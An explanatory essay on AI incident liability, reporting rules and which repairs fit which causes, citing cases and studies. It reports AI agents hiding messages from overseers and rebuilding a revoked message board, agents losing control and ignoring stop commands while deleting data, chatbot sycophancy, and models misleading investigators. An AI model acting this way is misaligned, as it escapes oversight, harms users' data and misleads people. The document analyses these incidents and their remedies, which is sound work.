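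When harm has several causes, the Directive is more favourable to injured people than the law in many American states. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover all of it from any one of them, and that company can then pursue the others for their shares. An outsider's contribution does not reduce what a manufacturer owes, even if the outsider is a criminal who exploited a weakness in its software. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom they are responsible, can reduce it. In the Key Largo case, the victims were bystanders and the careless driver was a third party, so under the EU rule Tesla would have owed them all of the compensation instead of 33 per cent.

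A deployer that puts a model into its own product is liable for defects in the model as well as in the rest of the product. If the model was defective, its developer is also liable, but has a defence if the fault lies in the deployer's design or instructions. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model outside the developer's control, and then supplies it, legally becomes its manufacturer. Parties will probably often dispute how much retraining counts as a substantial modification.

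Many AI incidents still fall outside the Directive because of the kind of harm they cause. The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. Starbucks workers with unstable incomes would have no claim under it, and neither would a business whose live database was deleted by an AI agent. They would have to rely on contracts or other laws.

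### How far the Directive has reached

The new rules cover only products that companies first supply after 8 December 2026, so courts have not yet applied them to any AI case. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. According to the recitals, an AI system's continuous learning can also count as such a modification. A chatbot that its developer changes every few weeks may therefore come under the new rules fairly soon.

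Each member state has to turn the Directive into national law, and many are late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, three had finished by about September 2026 (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve had draft laws. France, Austria and Ireland were among seven that had taken first steps but published no draft (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2026). Germany was one of the twelve with a draft, and its parliament passed the law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The law will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

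The delays matter because a person generally can't sue a private company under a directive that their own country has not put into law. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they would find it difficult to read new presumptions into an old statute. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) finds that even the states that act on time differ, for instance over compensation for non-material damage such as pain and suffering. Businesses are most worried about the presumptions. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents businesses, has asked the European Commission for guidance on how courts should apply the presumptions.

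### California's suit against OpenAI

Product liability is of little use after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, in which no consumer bought the product and no one was physically injured. California has used broader laws. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. In September 2025, he had told Bloomberg Law that he was "encouraged" by the company's actions after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide (*California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025).

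California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's safety or rights). Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it has obstructed his investigation.

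OpenAI had called the attack a rare and unexpected confluence of events, but Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable". They could agree on every technical cause and still disagree about whether it was foreseeable, because his case rests on what OpenAI knew and chose to do. If the warnings in May and June were as clear as he alleges, it matters little to his case whether the agents were mainly looking for answers or for information about the scorer.

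OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards. Sharing the problem with competitors doesn't excuse OpenAI, and it may even make the attack look more foreseeable. The shared problem is a more reasonable objection to suing one company when the remedy would have to be a standard for all of them.

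As well as seeking penalties, Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works, which is an unusual remedy for a case about a past incident. A company can pay damages and carry on as before, but this order would require a repair. The judge would have to decide which repair to require, with much less technical knowledge than OpenAI has.

Bonta's allegations are unproven, and public nuisance is an uncertain basis for a claim. A California appeals court accepted it in 2017 against companies that had promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected it in 2021 in a case about opioid marketing.

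### Causes in reporting rules

Lawsuits come late and usually concern one harm. Regulators can learn about causes sooner if developers have to report incidents, but the main reporting rules differ in how much information about causes they require.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline for the first report | Information about causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The likely cause at first, the root cause in the final report |
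| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models that have signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A root cause analysis |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | A short description of the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours | A short description of the incident |

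Article 73's start date is less settled than the rest of the table. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 set it at 2 August 2026, but the article applies only to high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and govern those systems, to as late as December 2027 for many of them and August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. Reporting under Article 73 can have little practical effect before those rules apply.

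The Commission's 2025 code of practice requires the most useful information about interactions. A developer's root cause analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. Reporting only "model error" would not meet this requirement. But the code is voluntary, and a developer may not be able to see what a deployer's platform added to the conversation.

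California and New York require reports mainly so that officials learn of a danger quickly. Under SB 53, a developer gives the date of the event, the reason it qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use of a model. An official could learn from this that a model had deceived its developer, but perhaps not why. The two states also set a high threshold. Under the Californian definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote, a loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have met that clause. This may help explain why Bonta turned to older laws.

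Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that root cause analyses will be unreliable until someone sets standards for them. They recommend making reports less burdensome to submit and collecting them from the whole supply chain, since a developer cannot observe most of what happens to a model that anyone can download. They also warn that models trained by reinforcement learning have an incentive to mislead investigators. A legally required root cause analysis may therefore be inaccurate.

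### Many hands and human scapegoats

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum describes how responsibility for computer failures gets lost. One reason is "many hands". When dozens of people design, build, sell and operate a system, each may have contributed too little to seem responsible for the result. Her main example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Programmers had made errors, but the manufacturer had also removed physical safety locks used in earlier models and was slow to believe the hospitals' reports.

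Nissenbaum also objects to the use of "bugs" as an excuse. Programmers treat bugs as inevitable, so the harm they cause can seem unfortunate but nobody's fault. She accepts that no one can remove every bug, but argues that this doesn't excuse the ones careful testing would have found. Her argument applies equally to interaction effects. A company can't predict all of them, but it can reasonably be expected to test for common ones, such as those that arise in long conversations.

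The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite failure, in which one person gets too much of the blame. She calls a human operator a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a system they had little control over. This protects the technology and the company, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where early accounts blamed the operators.

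The Tempe crash fits her description fairly well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The operator bore some blame, but the NTSB had criticised Uber too, and only the operator faced criminal charges. Uber settled with the victim's family.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined who had responded publicly to the 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had begun tagging official responses from developers and deployers, and had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents. Only 5 of the 163 were official statements that a responsible company had made on its own initiative, and none of the 5 explained in any detail what the company had learned or would change.

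Most of the other tagged reports were reactions from victims, legislators and the public, or remarks that journalists and regulators had obtained from the companies. In these remarks, the companies often blamed someone else. When an algorithm for detecting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could adapt it to their own practice. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running AI-written articles by invented authors, said that a supplier had assured it that humans wrote the articles.

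Knowing who was responsible did not seem to make a response more likely. The same organisation was both developer and deployer in 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with a tagged response. That is 16 incidents out of 48, when about 22 would match the overall rate, so the gap could be due to chance. The pattern is clearer for incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, which made up 9 per cent of the total but 29 per cent of those with responses, because parents and politicians who had no one to hold responsible demanded new laws.

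Richards and colleagues also found no cases in which a large technology company responded after another business had deployed its language model, although such companies had sometimes responded when they deployed a similar model themselves. This is what Nissenbaum's argument would predict, but the evidence is thin because a company may have responded without an editor tagging the response. Public blame can also shift towards a company. After several Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, journalists began to ask why Tesla was allowed to sell the system rather than why the drivers had looked away.

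### Whether sharing liability weakens repair

Someone who accepts all this might want courts to hold everyone who contributed responsible. The main objection is that dividing liability can leave nobody with enough reason to make a repair. Suppose a deployer could change a setting for $40,000 and prevent $100,000 of harm. If it has to pay for all the harm, the repair saves it $60,000. If a court divides the cost equally among the deployer, the developer, a hospital and a doctor, the deployer's share is $25,000, and the repair would leave it worse off:

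25,000 − 40,000 = −15,000

If the deployer made the change, the other three would save $75,000 between them, so they could afford to pay the deployer to make it. Companies with a contract can agree on such a payment in advance, but this is usually not possible between a developer and thousands of small deployers, or between a hospital's patients and a distant supplier.

The EU's rule that an injured person can recover everything from any liable company only partly resolves the objection. It protects the person if one company is bankrupt or abroad, but the company that pays can recover part of the money from the others, which may bring its own share back to $25,000. Negligence law works better when the other three took reasonable care, because they owe nothing and the deployer that skipped a cheap repair has to pay for all the harm.

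Nissenbaum responds by separating accountability from compensation. Compensation has to be divided among those who owe it, but each party's obligation to explain and correct its own part does not shrink when others have the same obligation. The engineers who left out a safeguard and the managers who rushed the release can each be fully answerable for what they did. A regulator can require each to make a separate repair, though this could waste money if one repair would be enough.

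In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi instead proposed placing the cost on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. In the example, the deployer would bear the cost, even if the model was also flawed. This gives one party the incentive to prevent accidents, even when they have several causes. To apply the rule, a court would need to know what each possible repair would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented.

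## Which repairs fit which causes

A court applying Calabresi's rule would have to predict how much harm each repair would prevent. Engineers can check such predictions, because what happens after a repair is evidence about the cause. If they correct one part and the failure stops, that part is more likely to have been defective. If the failure recurs in another way, the diagnosis was probably wrong or incomplete.

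### When a failure comes back

Microsoft's Copilot chatbot falsely presented a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. According to Wang and colleagues, the false result stayed removed for only three days, and the answers kept changing daily. Copilot writes a new answer each time, probably from articles that put the journalist's name next to the crimes, so blocking one answer did not prevent later false ones. Deletion would probably have been enough if the cause had been a single stored sentence.

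The agents that attacked Hugging Face set up a new message board within days of OpenAI rebuilding the package service after an outage, this time writing their messages as directory names. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI had revoked the agents' ability to post. OpenAI later described the loss of the old messages as a side effect of the rebuild, and wrote that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board. If Fortune is right, a deliberate repair failed, which is strong evidence that the cause was not just one loose permission. If OpenAI is right, nobody had yet tried to stop the messages, so their return shows only that the agents still tended to send them.

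It is harder to interpret a failure that doesn't come back. Suppose a failure occurs once in 1,000 sessions on average, and a company makes a change that has no effect. The chance of seeing no failure in the next 500 sessions is still 61 per cent:

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

The company would need about 3,000 sessions without a failure before that chance fell to 5 per cent. The sessions would also have to be as risky as before, unlike Waymo's trips while schools were closed. People may also stop reporting a failure while it is still happening.

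Companies often make several repairs at once. After the July attack, OpenAI changed its test environments, monitoring, training and procedures at about the same time. That was sensible, but if no similar attack follows, nobody will know which change prevented it. To find out, OpenAI could remove the repairs one at a time in a sealed copy of the environment, much as Anthropic removed lines from Claude's instructions.

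One change can end an interaction effect, as the table in the opening section shows, so even a single repair that clearly works doesn't prove that the cause lay in one component.

### What each repair can stop

The table lists the main repairs roughly in order of reach, from changes to a model's output to changes in the organisation around it.

| Repair | What it can stop | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
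| Output filter or new instruction | A known kind of output, often within hours | The tendency behind it, and cases nobody anticipated |
| Rollback | A fault that a recent change introduced | Faults that the earlier version shared |
| Retraining | A tendency, wherever people use the new model | Situations unlike the training examples |
| Narrower permissions | Forbidden actions, whatever the model does | Harm from actions that the task requires |
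| Approval steps, stop buttons and undo | Mistakes that a person notices in time | Very fast actions, and approvals given out of habit |
| Session limits | Harm that builds up over a long conversation | Harm in short conversations |
| Monitoring | The spread of a failure, if someone acts on the alert | The cause |
| Withdrawal from a use | All harm from that use | Whatever people needed the system for |
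| Staffing and incentives | Decisions that keep letting similar faults through | Faults already in the product |

Instructions can work better than their place at the top suggests. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had simulated users pressure eight current chatbots over five messages, for instance by asking for support in a dispute with a colleague. With an ordinary prompt, the chatbots gave in or flattered the user in 26 to 64 per cent of conversations. An instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced the rate from 27.4 to 3.1 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers favoured scenarios that one of the eight models had already failed.

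The instruction also made the chatbots colder. In a separate set of conversations, Gemini ignored or distorted what the user had confided 41.8 per cent of the time, up from 5.5 per cent. A prompt that asked for warmth as well as accuracy avoided this problem and still cut Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9 per cent. However, Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. An instruction also protects only the products that include it, so a company that builds its own product on the same model has to add it separately.

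### Why retraining is not a patch

When a programmer corrects a faulty line of code, most of the program stays the same, and rerunning the failed case shows whether the correction works. Retraining changes many of a model's parameters at once, and those parameters also produce the rest of its behaviour. The developer supplies examples or rewards to teach the intended behaviour, but the model may learn to behave well only in situations like the examples, or to give whatever answers score well.

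OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows why developers have to repeat all their tests after retraining. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, using a sycophancy score as one of the rewards. On a difficult set of conversations, the faster version of GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at withholding illicit advice, but significantly worse at avoiding threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI judged the failures on sexually exploitative content to be of low severity. The model also did worse in tests of whether users could override a product's standing instructions. These declines can't be attributed to the sycophancy training, because so much else changed between the two models.

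Reducing sycophancy could also make a model worse at accepting corrections. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt an answer endorsed by a user with how often they adopt one endorsed by a supposedly reliable source. In half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the endorsed answer was correct. The two rates rose and fell together across models, and also when the researchers tried to reduce sycophancy with instructions or by adjusting the model's internal signals. They did not test retraining, but a developer who retrains a model to reduce sycophancy should check whether it also becomes less likely to accept corrections.

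Pulipaka and colleagues did not find this problem: none of their eight chatbots, with either the ordinary or the accuracy prompt, stuck to a position it should have changed. The results may differ because their simulated users gave evidence, such as a message in which a colleague admitted causing a delay, while in the other experiment someone merely endorsed an answer. If so, a less sycophantic chatbot would still accept a well-supported correction but might ignore a user who is right and can't prove it.

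### Sycophancy since the 2025 rollback

OpenAI's rollback ended the sudden rise in flattery of April 2025, but the restored version of GPT-4o was still sycophantic. Retraining reduced sycophancy further. In OpenAI's tests on fixed conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the faster GPT-5. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers became 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying ones. If OpenAI used similar scoring for the tests and the training, some of this fall may only show that the model had learned to produce answers that score well. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomes the improvement but warns that training against a particular behaviour can make that behaviour harder to notice.

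An independent audit supports the claim that sycophancy fell. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used 20-turn conversations in which another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after weighting for severity. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per turn. The audit covered only 14 conversations in each setting, and the human graders agreed only moderately.

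The audit also shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. In August 2025, GPT-5 behaved badly about ten times as often as it behaved well when used through its programming interface. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name was the same. GPT-4o also showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as in the chat window. A company that tests a repair in one setting may therefore learn little about the version its users have.

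Neither the rollback nor the retraining removed the pressure to please users. Users found GPT-5 too formal, so OpenAI soon began making it "warmer and friendlier", according to an announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on the company's forum. The new phrases included "Good question" and "Great start". OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy, but as Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* points out, it didn't explain how praising users' questions differs from sycophancy.

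Later comparisons suggest that sycophancy is common to the whole industry. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024. Google's models got worse and then recovered, with average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0 in *The Granularity Gap* (2026).

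Conlon and Schwardmann rated only each model's first reply, but 94 per cent of the sycophantic failures that Pulipaka and colleagues found came later in the conversation. A model could therefore have become more or less sycophantic under pressure without affecting this trend. Still, the tendency appears in models from 17 companies, so one company's faulty update can't explain it. A shared practice, such as training on answers that people like, is a more plausible cause.

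It is less clear how much harm the remaining sycophancy does. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Talking to an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, even though the chatbot favoured each person's own view. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic reduced this effect but didn't drive people further apart than having no chatbot. These were short economic tasks, so the result is little reason to think sycophancy is harmless for someone in despair who talks to a chatbot for months.

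### Permissions and controls for users

An agent can disobey an instruction, as Replit's agent did during Lemkin's code freeze, but it can't exceed its permissions unless it finds a flaw in the system that enforces them. Narrowing permissions is therefore a good repair even when nobody understands why the model misbehaved. It doesn't help if the task requires the dangerous permission.

Wang and colleagues found that users often had no option between letting an agent run and switching it off. They needed ways to limit the agent beforehand, stop it while it worked and undo what it had done. An agent called OpenClaw started deleting the email of a Meta employee who works on AI alignment, and kept going despite repeated commands from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. In Germany, an Amazon Alexa speaker began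 playing loud music at 2 a.m. while its owner was out, and he couldn't stop it from his phone. The police entered his flat and unplugged it.

Companies often add an approval step after such incidents. Wang and colleagues list several ways this can fail: the agent may skip the step, the step may not cover the one action that matters, or the person may approve requests without reading them. The agent may also inherit the authority of the person who should have been checking it, as happened with Amazon's Kiro. These cases come from a collection of failures, so they show what can go wrong with approvals but not how often approvals prevent harm.

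After Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist during a two-hour conversation, the company limited the length of sessions. This was a reasonable quick repair because Microsoft could make it without knowing what caused the behaviour. Session limits would do much less about sycophancy. The conversations in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests had only five replies, so a limit short enough to prevent most of the sycophancy in them would make a chatbot nearly useless.

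Withdrawing a tool is an even blunter response. Figma, a design software company, disabled its Make Design tool after the tool repeatedly copied Apple's weather app. By the standard in the opening section, this contained the problem but did not repair it, because customers lost the tool altogether.

### Monitoring and containment

A monitor is useful only if someone can act on its warning in time. In the incidents that Paul and Nandy collected, engineers took an average of 12 minutes to detect crashes but 4.2 days to detect failures in which the system kept giving wrong answers. Automatic checks on answer quality could shorten that delay. But even a prompt alert does little good if staff let the run continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut down the activity automatically.

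Paul and Nandy also tested ways to contain a failure in their six-component system, running each of 23 faults 100 times with and without each safeguard. A "circuit breaker" stops sending requests to a component after five failures in 30 seconds and returns a prepared reply. With it, a failure reached an average of 0.4 components, down from 3.8. Giving each component its own memory and request limits cut the share of simultaneous requests affected from 78 to 28 per cent. With at least three safeguards, the system recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes with basic monitoring.

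These measure how far a failure spread and how long it lasted, not whether the underlying fault came back. The comparison also overstates the benefit of the safeguards, as Paul and Nandy acknowledge, because the basic system lacked simple protections that many companies already use, such as waiting longer between retries. Containment is still useful for faults that nobody can remove, including many model flaws.

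### Staffing and incentives

If the same company keeps releasing systems with similar faults, the cause probably includes how it makes decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing shortly before the sycophantic update. More time might have helped, but only if someone had used it to test for sycophancy or to act on the testers' doubts.

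Incentives are harder for an outsider to judge. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one on a five-point scale, and were slightly less willing to use it again. This suggests that companies gain little by making current models more flattering. But the *New York Times*' sources at OpenAI said that the sycophantic GPT-4o had brought users back more often, and a rating after one task may not predict how often people return. A company that rewards its staff for increasing daily use could still drift towards making its models more flattering, even if customers say they dislike flattery.

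### An agent that deletes data

A Cursor agent running Claude deleted a database at the hosting company Railway in nine seconds, and the incident shows how these repairs work together. According to Wang and colleagues, the database belonged to the company PocketOS, and the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment. It used an access token created for managing web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to destroy live data.

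| Repair | Who can make it | Effect on this deletion | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: train it to stop before irreversible commands | Anthropic | Less likely | Rare lapses over a very large number of tasks |
| Permission: limit each token to one purpose | Railway | Impossible with this token | The agent finds a more powerful token |
| Interface: require approval to delete live data | Cursor | Prevented if the user reads the request | Habitual approval, or a command the check misses |
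| Interface: keep deleted data and backups for several days | Railway | Reversible | An outage until someone restores the data |
| Organisation: control which tokens agents can reach, and store a copy elsewhere | PocketOS | Less likely, and less damaging | Nobody keeps the controls or the copy up to date |

Neither a stop button nor Railway's staff watching a monitor would have helped much, because nobody can respond to an alert within nine seconds. Retraining would help, but probably not enough. Suppose an agent deletes live data in one of every 10,000 tasks, and retraining makes this ten times rarer. If customers run a total of 1,000 tasks a day, the agent would still delete live data every 100 days on average, instead of every 10.

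Railway's token repair looks like the best place to start because it would protect all of Railway's customers from this mistake, whichever model they used and whether an agent or a person made it. On that view, the token was a fixable defect, even though the agent's decision to use it was also a cause. Anthropic's repair would be less certain to work, but it would also make deletions rarer on other platforms.

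Google's Antigravity agent erased a user's drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files, using a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Restricting the agent to the project's folder would have prevented the loss. But Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, reportedly deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop. Tidying can require permission to remove files, so narrower permissions might have made the agent useless. Moving the files to a recycle bin would have let the agent tidy the desktop and the family recover the photographs. Calabresi's rule would therefore probably put the cost on Railway for the lost database and on Anthropic for the lost photographs, although Claude made the damaging choice in both cases.
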